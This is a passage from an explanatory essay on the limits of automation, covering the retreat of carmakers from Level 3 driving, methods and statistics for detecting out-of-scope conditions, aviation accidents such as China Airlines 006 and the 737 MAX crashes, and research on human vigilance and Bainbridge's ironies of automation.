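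According to TÜV Rheinland, which carried out those tests, the conditions included driving in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle, at temperatures above 4 °C. The vehicle ahead has just driven over the same stretch of road, which probably makes an unexpected hazard in the lane less likely. The driver did not have to check any of this, because the button worked only when every condition held. If the car encountered roadworks or missing lane markings, an alarm prompted the driver to take the wheel, and if the driver did not, the car made an emergency stop.

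The operating conditions were different in the United States. Nevada accepted the system in January 2023, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit in June (California DMV, 2023). In California the car could drive itself only on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). The permit excluded roadworks, flooded roads, heavy rain, heavy fog and any other weather found to affect the system's performance. This last condition is hard to test because the car has to detect that its own perception has become worse.

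To detect some of these conditions, Mercedes-Benz fitted a wetness sensor in the wheel well, microphones for emergency sirens, a camera in the rear window and lidar, which measures distances with laser light (Mercedes-Benz, 2023). According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, the water sensors tracked how slippery the road was and whether spray might obscure the other sensors. Precise satellite positioning restricted the system to highways that Mercedes-Benz had mapped. The company relied on the driver for whatever the sensors missed, and the subscription terms of Mercedes-Benz USA required users to take over when prompted "or due to obvious circumstances".

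Manufacturers and authorities can both help set this scope. California requires the manufacturer to identify the car's operational design domain and describe the common conditions in which it cannot operate, and the state then writes limits into the permit. Germany gives authorities a more direct part for vehicles with no driver. An ordinance among the papers of the Bundestag, the German parliament, provides for authorities to approve the "defined operating areas" in which such vehicles may run.

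### The retreat from Level 3

Drive Pilot cost at least €5,950 in Germany, on a car that started at €126,830 in 2021. American buyers paid $2,500 a year and needed a car with the right hardware. Only 65 cars with the system were for sale in California when Fortune (2024) reported on the state's records.

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot, leaving it out of the facelifted S-Class. A spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran) reports that he expected a more useful system within two or three years. The company also told WardsAuto that it paused the system partly because certifying a Level 3 system state by state was difficult. Mercedes-Benz still intended then to build a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles an hour.

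By November 2026, Mercedes-Benz had changed its plan. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that the early Level 3 system had been of very limited practical use. 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) reported that the company would concentrate on Level 2 and later go straight to Level 4. Burzer said that a company that launches a technology too early may have to go back and study what customers need. He expects Level 4 cars to enter production only after 2030, and then gradually.

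Mercedes-Benz is selling a supervised system in place of Drive Pilot. The new system, which the company calls Level 2++, drives from one address to another, including on city streets, while the driver watches the road. According to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, selected owners in California will get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the United States will follow in spring 2027.

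BMW made the same choice within weeks. Its Personal Pilot L3, an option on the 7 Series from March 2024, drove at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. It worked in the dark, which BMW Group (2023) advertised as a first, but not in rain, in roadworks, at toll plazas or below 3 °C, according to BMWBLOG. In March 2026 BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, confirmed that the facelifted 7 Series would not have it, because too few customers wanted it to make it profitable. Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW was still blaming weak demand in November, while continuing to develop the technology.

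In February 2025 Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced that its Level 3 technology was ready to deploy, but it never sold the system. It later shelved the project over cost, technical challenges and doubts about demand, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on three carmakers' retreat from Level 3.

### Narrow scope, cost, demand and law

Narrow scope clearly hurt these products, but it is hard to tell how much, because they were also expensive. The closest comparison is within BMW's own range. heise's *Autonomous Driving* puts the price of the Level 3 option at €6,000 (BMWBLOG found it listed at €5,110) and that of BMW's newer Level 2 package, on the iX3, at €1,450. The Level 2 package steers at up to 130 km/h and handles traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The Level 3 option let the driver read a book, but only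 in slow traffic and decent weather. The companies concluded that buyers would rather have help on most of the journey than be able to stop watching on a small part of it. However, the Level 3 option cost about four times as much and went into different cars, so this comparison cannot show what buyers would have chosen at equal prices.

The German speed increase is a better test of scope by itself, because Mercedes-Benz raised the limit from 60 to 95 km/h without changing the price. About a year later it dropped the system from the S-Class, for lack of interest according to heise, so a moderate widening of scope was not enough. Scope can still matter, because a driver who wants to travel at 130 km/h gains little from a system that stays in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle at 95.

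Most of the cost comes instead from the fallback. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely for a while after a part fails, because the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film. Drive Pilot therefore had two sets of steering and braking actuators and a second electrical supply. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz would mainly have to add redundant steering, braking and power to turn its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one. BMW's system also needed lidar, powerful computers and extra validation, according to Carscoops. The duplicated hardware costs about the same however much the owner uses the system, so a narrow scope gives the buyer fewer useful minutes for the money.

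Mercedes-Benz's legal explanation fits America better than Germany. The company points out that each American state requires separate certification, and two states make a small market. In Germany, one approval covered the entire motorway network, and the law allowed Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, well above what either company's system could do. Both companies withdrew there too, so although the law may have made the American business worse, it cannot be the main reason for the retreat.

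Neither BMW nor Mercedes-Benz cited crashes, or failures to recognise the limits of the domain, as a reason for stopping. That is weak evidence of safety, since a few cars in slow traffic would have few crashes anyway. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that BMW's narrow domain and high price kept the system a novelty, and that BMW managed the problem of handing over to the driver without solving it. On that view, the narrow scope was a way of coping with the handover problem, which a wider scope would have brought back.

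### General Motors' wider scope

General Motors is attempting the wider version. In October 2026 it confirmed that the updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ would let drivers look away from the road on highways, and that full-size petrol SUVs and light pickup trucks would follow. Earlier reports put the mapped network at about 600,000 miles in North America. A person would still have to drive on exit ramps and complicated city streets. Walford reports that test vehicles have covered more than five million miles in eight months. They carry lidar and redundant steering, braking and power, so General Motors has accepted the costs that BMW could not recover. It has not announced a price, and only a few states, including California and Nevada, currently permit this kind of driving.

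If General Motors succeeds, that would suggest the German systems failed because they were too narrow, though a lower price or different customers could also explain its success. General Motors also hopes to spread the cost over its best-selling vehicles, which neither German company tried.

The press has called the Escalade's system Level 3, but Anderson rejects the label. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," he said, adding that the company would build a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision. That description would also fit a Level 3 car. The Escalade will reach Level 4 only if it can always stop safely when nobody takes over before the exit ramp.

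## Who notices that conditions are exceptional

A car can stop safely at the edge of its scope only if something detects that edge. The car can easily anticipate an exit ramp from its map, but it has to recognise a mattress in the lane, a bent sensor or an unfamiliar road sign from its own measurements. Engineers have several methods of detecting such exceptions, but each misses some.

### Limit checks and sensor comparisons

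The simplest method is a limit check, such as a boiler's cut-out. A limit check sounds an alarm when a single measurement passes a fixed value. It misses any fault that doesn't change the measurement and any false reading within the permitted range, such as the 15 °C from the stuck office sensor.

Some machines also check a sensor's wiring. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a computer monitors the electrical circuit of each vane that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the circuit breaks, the computer stops labeling the vane's readings as valid. But if a bird bends the vane, the circuit still works, so the computer passes on false readings labeled as valid. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), calls these readings "valid erroneous" data in its review of the aircraft.

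A machine can catch this kind of fault by comparing two sensors and sounding an alarm when their readings differ by more than a threshold. For the 737 MAX, Boeing eventually chose 5.5 degrees. The threshold had to be large enough to allow for manufacturing tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft, but small enough to catch a dangerous error. The comparison would miss a vane that is four degrees out, or two vanes that a workshop had miscalibrated in the same way. It also cannot show which sensor is wrong, so the machine usually has to stop using both unless it has a third.

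### Checks against the operational design domain

A check against the operational design domain compares measurements such as position and speed with the ranges the designers listed, and triggers when one is out of range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these checks as simple rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The checks miss failures that happen while every condition is met, and conditions that no sensor measures.

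Dario and colleagues ran into the second problem in an experiment with software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The software's domain required clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a position and attitude within a cone-shaped approach path up to three nautical miles long. The picture collection had no weather information, so the researchers' monitor could check only the cone. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training pictures were inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest.

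### Detecting the limits of learned software

Engineers trained the runway finder on examples instead of writing rules for it. Such learned software is useful where nobody can write adequate rules, but the lack of rules also means that nobody has a list of what it can recognise.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the software may not have learned it from the few training pictures that included it. The software may also have failed to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings left a gap. A check on the car's location would show that it was in China but would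 not reveal the other two problems.

One way to look for such gaps is out-of-distribution detection, which raises an alarm when a picture differs too much from the training pictures. Dario and colleagues measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of varied detail and number of edges. Their monitor rejected a picture if any of these values fell in the extreme tails of the training range, such as the outermost 1%. This kind of test can respond to fog, darkness or a blurred lens, but it misses an unfamiliar object in an ordinary-looking picture, such as a horse on a motorway at noon. More elaborate tests try to compare the content of pictures, which is harder. Tests for unfamiliarity also raise false alarms, because the software may interpret an unfamiliar picture correctly.

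Uncertainty estimates check the software's answer instead of its input. The simplest method rejects answers to which the software gives a low confidence score. However, neural networks, the most common kind of learned software for pictures, often give high scores to wrong answers. Another method trains several networks separately and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty, but networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake. Related checks compare the network's internal signals with those it produced when it was right, or look for inconsistencies over time, such as a runway that disappears for one frame.

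### A test with runway pictures

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated pictures of runways that the software had not seen in training. One checked the approach cone, one tested for unfamiliar pictures, and one compared the network's internal signals with those from correct answers. Without a monitor, the software was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, under a strict standard for how closely it had to locate the runway. The table gives their results as percentages of all pictures. The last column shows, by calculation, how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

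| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the missed errors by rejecting 41% of the pictures, but random rejection at that rate would have done nearly as well. Only the check on internal signals was clearly better than chance. The monitors were simple ones, chosen to illustrate the researchers' categories, and they judged each picture separately, whereas a landing aircraft would have a continuous stream. More sophisticated monitors would presumably do better. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

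The monitors performed differently when the researchers damaged the pictures with noise, blur or artificial fog. Under the heaviest noise, the software was wrong on 81.6% of pictures, and the internal check caught errors on only 4.7%, probably because the noise disrupted the signals it relied on. The test for unfamiliar pictures caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture, which is reasonable when four answers in five are wrong. Under the lightest noise, it still rejected almost every picture, although the software was right about two-thirds of the time.

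### When the machine reports the exception

In the best case, the machine detects the exception and reports it. ARC Advisory Group gives the example of an industrial plant that detects a pump is about to fail and switches to a standby pump. It notifies the staff when it detects the problem and again when it has made the switch. The staff then know that the plant is running on its spare, and they can repair the first pump before the second fails.

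A crew is less likely to respond in time without a warning that conditions are exceptional, but a warning does not guarantee a good outcome. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected with a warning after the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the crew then lost control of the aircraft.

### When it compensates until it cannot

A machine can also correct for a problem so smoothly that nobody notices how serious it has become. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco. When the automatic throttle increased power after turbulence, the outer right engine did not respond. With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the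 control wheel to the left.

The flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how the autopilot's correction grew. At 10:12:30 the wheel was about 7° to the left. The engine then stopped producing power altogether, and within 40 seconds the wheel had moved to about 20°. At 10:13:43 it reached 22.9°, the furthest the autopilot could turn it. The aircraft was still banked slightly to the left, so the attitude display looked normal. Fifteen seconds later the wings were level, and then the right wing began to drop. At 10:14:50, when the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, the aircraft was banked 64° to the right.

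The aircraft rolled over and dived through cloud, and the captain could not stabilise it until it had fallen to about 9,500 feet. It landed in San Francisco with large parts of its tail missing and two people seriously injured.

The crew knew that the engine had failed but did not notice how much the autopilot was doing to keep the aircraft level. The heading changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes, and the captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign of trouble in the cockpit was the angle of the control wheel, which pilots did not routinely check. An alarm set to sound when the wheel reached 15° would have warned the captain at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and 100 seconds before he disconnected it.

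The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to correct the imbalance with the rudder and then disconnect the autopilot. The investigators acknowledged that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but made no recommendations.

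### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used the same accident in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, to argue that the design was at fault for giving poor feedback, not for automating too much. In his view, automatic equipment had reached an awkward intermediate stage where it could take over people's work but could not handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed as a human colleague would. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

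Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, both arrangements automate the flying. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably remark on it and wonder why. Norman supports this with a pilot's report from 1987, in which an autopilot had been compensating for a fuel leak that left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The crew found the leak only because the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and see that the wheel was turned to one side.

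Norman writes that the crew of Flight 006 had too little time to determine the cause, but the NTSB's timeline shows that they had identified the failed engine well before the dive. His thought experiment also relies on a talkative first officer, and another of his cases shows that crews can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead. The first officer had called out that they were too low, but the captain rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not seem strange. Norman uses this case, which involved no automation, to show that poor feedback is dangerous in itself, but it also shows that putting a person at the controls does not guarantee good feedback.

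Norman is still right that the most useful remedy is a design change. The captain should have watched his instruments, as the NTSB found, but a design change would also help the next captain who gets distracted. Silent compensation is one of the easier exceptions to detect, because the controller already has the number it needs to report, which is how much of its available correction it has used. Presenting that number well is harder. Norman objected to single-threshold alarms because cockpits already had too many unreliable alarms. He wanted continuous, natural feedback instead, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

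### When it never detects the exception

The Boeing 737 MAX has software called MCAS, which adjusts the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines made the controls feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original software acted on only one.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, a workshop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors by 21 degrees, and mechanics did not notice when they installed it. The sensor's circuit was intact, so the computer labelled its readings as valid. MCAS responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The pilots could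 interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. MCAS was working as designed and could not detect that its input was false.

Indonesia's final report lists reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The aircraft had an alert for disagreement between the sensors, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, which made it harder for the pilots to detect the fault themselves.

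After the crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could work out the problem, because the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. It ordered airlines to follow a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft type keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had begun to give false readings ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The false readings also set off the stall warning, so the crew were warned of a stall that was not happening, while the software pushing the nose down had not detected anything wrong.

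The revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The Lion Air sensor's error was almost four times that. Boeing also limited how far and how often MCAS can move the tail, because a comparison can still miss a fault. The FAA now required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew responded. Switching MCAS off is a good response because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight. A car that can no longer rely on its cameras at motorway speed has no equally simple option.

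### False alarms and missed exceptions

Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms if exceptions are rare. Suppose a car meets one exception every 10,000 km, and its detector catches 99% of them but raises one false alarm every 1,000 km. Over a million kilometres, the detector catches 99 of the 100 exceptions and raises 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 1,099 alarms are real.

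If there are *r* exceptions per kilometre, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of them and raises *f* false alarms per kilometre, the share of alarms that are real is *rd/(rd + f)*. The detector misses *r(1 − d)* exceptions per kilometre.

Most detectors have a threshold that engineers can move. Suppose this one computes a score every 100 metres for how unusual conditions are, and sounds the alarm when the score is high enough. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary conditions and a higher one for exceptions, then moving the threshold by half a standard deviation at a time has these effects:

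| Threshold | Exceptions caught | Missed per million km | False alarms per million km | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a step lower | 99.8% | 0.24 | 6,400 | 1.5% |
| Original | 99% | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Half a step higher | 96.6% | 3.4 | 120 | 44% |
| One step higher | 90.8% | 9.2 | 12 | 88% |

The exact numbers depend on the bell curves, but changing the threshold to miss fewer exceptions causes more false alarms, and vice versa. Engineers can reduce both only with a detector that separates exceptions from ordinary conditions more clearly. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

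A driver and a manufacturer would judge the original setting differently. Someone who drives 15,000 km would get about 15 false alarms and one or two real ones a year, and the car would miss an exception once every 67 years on average. That driver would probably want fewer alarms. But if a manufacturer had 100,000 such cars on the road, they would miss 1,500 exceptions a year. At the highest threshold in the table, each driver would get a false alarm only once every five or six years, but the fleet would miss about 14,000 exceptions a year.

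Improving the rest of the car can also make its alarms less believable. If better software reduced exceptions to one per 100,000 km and the detector stayed the same, only about 1% of alarms would be real. The car would be safer overall, but its driver would have more reason to ignore the alarm.

### Why detection separates Level 2 from Level 3

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch whatever the system misses. At Level 3, the driver may be reading, so a problem that the system misses may go unnoticed unless it is obvious, such as a burst tyre. The system can request a takeover only if it has detected the problem.

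This makes the Level 3 detector much harder to build. Suppose that a Level 2 car meets 100 exceptions and its detector catches 90. If the driver catches nine of the remaining ten, one gets through. A Level 3 detector has to catch 99% by itself to do as well. Its designers cannot simply lower the threshold, because false alarms are more of a nuisance when they interrupt the reading or the film that the buyer paid to be able to enjoy than when the driver is already watching the road, as at Level 2.

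A system's level depends less on where it can drive than on who has to notice when it is wrong. A Level 2 system that needed a driver to notice would still be at Level 2 even if it drove in every city in the world. Because the driver is responsible for noticing the system's limits, a manufacturer can extend it from motorways to city streets without making it better at recognising them. This is why Mercedes-Benz's supervised replacement for Drive Pilot has a much wider scope.

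The comparison between the two detectors assumes that the Level 2 driver is watching and catches nine exceptions in ten. Norman, who later applied his argument to cars, doubted that people could be relied on to do this and warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

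## What happens to people who watch a reliable machine

A person who supervises a machine that seldom fails may miss a failure or handle it badly. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four reasons: the person stops noticing rare events, trusts the machine too much, loses track of what it is doing, or loses the skill to do its job by hand. Accidents often involve more than one of these, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A rest break, for example, restores a pilot's attention but not a skill the pilot has not used for years.

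### Declining vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on workload.

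Mackworth's test used a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or on only about 1% of its movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a break between them.

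People missed more skips after the first half-hour, and their accuracy did not recover during the watch. Shalev calls the decline drastic, whereas the National Academies chapter puts the initial drop in accuracy at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the loss usually came within the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A mid-watch telephone call encouraging people to try harder did the same for a time. Warning them to expect more signals because an aircraft had supposedly entered a danger zone made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the call's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement, since urging people to be attentive did not help by itself. They also describe an experiment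 in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about why people who see few signals miss more of them. These people may raise their threshold for reporting that something is wrong, or they may become worse at telling a signal from ordinary events. Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions on this. Klein and Feltmate add that some people may stop looking, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The remedy depends on the cause, because more frequent signals might lower a raised threshold, but someone who has looked away needs an alarm.

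The clock test is also much duller than most real work. The National Academies chapter describes several experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A motorway or a cockpit offers more to look at than a blank dial, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to when a driver's attention will fade. His experiments do show that an easy task, good training and strong motives are not enough to keep people alert.

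### Complacency

In this field, complacency means checking a machine too little because one assumes it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions and corrected most of them. The participants had to catch the rest.

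*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For some participants the computer always caught 14 of them, for others it always caught nine, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine. People with the alternating computer were soon detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with a consistent computer detected far fewer, and it made no clear difference whether that computer caught 14 or nine. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a consistent one improved but never caught up with those who had used the alternating one.

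In the 1993 experiments, the difference between steady and varying automation appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks. The instructions may also explain part of the effect, at least in the 1992 version, because the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Looking at the gauges less often was a reasonable response, and was a mistake only because the computer missed so much.

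People can become complacent about an alarm as well as a controller. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, killing all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley explain that the crew relied on a system to warn them if the aircraft was not ready for take-off, and that system had failed.

### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It differs from vigilance because a person can watch a display continuously without understanding it. Passengers often cannot retrace a route they watched through the windscreen, but the driver can, having had to choose each turning.

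In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices, and then made the program fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People lost less situation awareness when they kept more control over the decisions, and the researchers attributed the loss mainly to people reviewing the program's answers instead of working out their own.

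Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation with 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. To measure situation awareness, the researchers used a common method: they froze the simulation at random moments and asked the students what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. In other trials they returned the task to manual control three times, for a minute each time. While the automation worked, students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer planned together, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work.

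Situation awareness takes time to rebuild. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) reports that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who takes over from an automated car usually has a few seconds to get a feel for the traffic.

### Loss of skill

Skills fade without use, even when a person is alert and understands the situation. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and made it swing back and forth. She argues that an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction.

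These studies compared experts with beginners, so they do not measure how fast an expert's skill declines. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, also lists skill decay among the long-term effects of automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested for it more directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

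### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge combined these effects into an argument that researchers still cite more than 40 years later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including whatever they did not foresee.
2. The operator therefore takes over mainly when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
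3. The necessary skills and knowledge come from controlling the process, and they fade without practice.
4. A good decision also requires knowledge of the current state of the process, which takes time to build up.
5. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. A more advanced machine can depend more on its operator while giving that person less opportunity to prepare.

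The fifth premise is the weakest. Bainbridge calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", but Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with no other task did it well for half an hour at a time, and vigilance declines less on complicated displays. Her argument still holds if people can do it, but unreliably. The third premise is stronger for diagnosis than for hand control, if Casner's pilots are typical.

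The argument also applies only where somebody has to keep the process running. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when this is simple and cheap, as with a boiler. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. Her argument is most troubling for machines such as aircraft, which cannot stop and cannot always recover by themselves.

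She has a separate objection to asking people to check a computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which decisions to reject. A person could follow the computer's reasoning only if it used methods that people can understand and worked at a speed they can keep up with, even if this were less efficient.

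Lisanne Bainbridge saw problems with several obvious remedies. Operators who have to write down readings every hour can do so without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. She recommended alarms for rare events and automatic systems that fail obviously. Two years before China Airlines Flight 006, she warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for its effects until the failure is out of control.

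### Routine work and failures

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve routine performance but make failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automation and correlated these ranks with performance. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

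The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. Situation awareness also fell (−0.29), and workload tended to fall (−0.24), although the workload result was not quite statistically significant. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

There is little evidence from experts on routine work, and even less on failures. Only one of the four studies with non-student participants, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the job by hand after a failure, and it found no effect. In the experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning added, the nuclear operators had better situation awareness when more of their procedures were automated, the opposite of the usual prediction.

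Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect directly, with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They did not find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had done the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). They have a point, because a fair test has to include a real failure of automation that people have come to rely on, and such failures are hard to stage for experts who know they are in an experiment.

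A simpler process-control simulator did produce the effect. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had people run an imaginary chemical plant that took little training to operate. Full automation gave the best results in normal running and the worst after a fault. Manual control was less efficient but more stable. The studies may therefore conflict because they differ in the operators' expertise, the realism of the task or both. Experienced operators know the plant well enough to use the time that automation frees, whereas novices may just have less to think about.

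### Adaptive automation

One proposed way to avoid the trade-off is to vary the amount of automation during the work so that the operator stays involved. In adaptive automation, the system changes the amount itself, for example when the operator is overloaded or performing badly. In adaptable automation, the operator decides what to delegate.

Le Blanc and colleagues let people hand any of four tasks to the computer. During normal operation, this worked better than a fixed intermediate level of automation, but it did not improve people's situation awareness or their response to faults. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 psychology students, found no difference between the two.

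The results for adaptive automation are somewhat better. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the little research available for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Adaptive Automation*. They found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation, and helped operators recognise and recover from failures. In the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. Automating one task helped them with the others, and they were no worse at the automated task when they resumed manual control. However, the benefit shrank with practice, and each task was automated for only six people. Ten minutes is also much too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment cannot show that adaptive automation preserves skills over months or years.

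### A better machine with a worse supervisor

Making a machine more reliable can make the machine and its supervisor together less reliable. Suppose a machine fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of the failures. In 10,000 hours it fails 100 times, and one failure gets through. Engineers then improve the machine so that it fails once every 1,000 hours. The supervisor now has less practice and less reason to pay attention, and catches only 80% of the failures. In 10,000 hours the machine fails ten times, and two failures get through, twice as many as before.

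If the machine fails *λ* times an hour and the supervisor catches a fraction *c* of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is *λ(1 − c)*. Making the machine ten times as reliable lowers that rate only if the share of failures the supervisor misses grows less than tenfold. In this example, that share grew twentyfold, from 1% to 20%. The supervisor would have had to catch 90% of the failures to keep the rate unchanged.

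The table below continues the example with invented catch rates.

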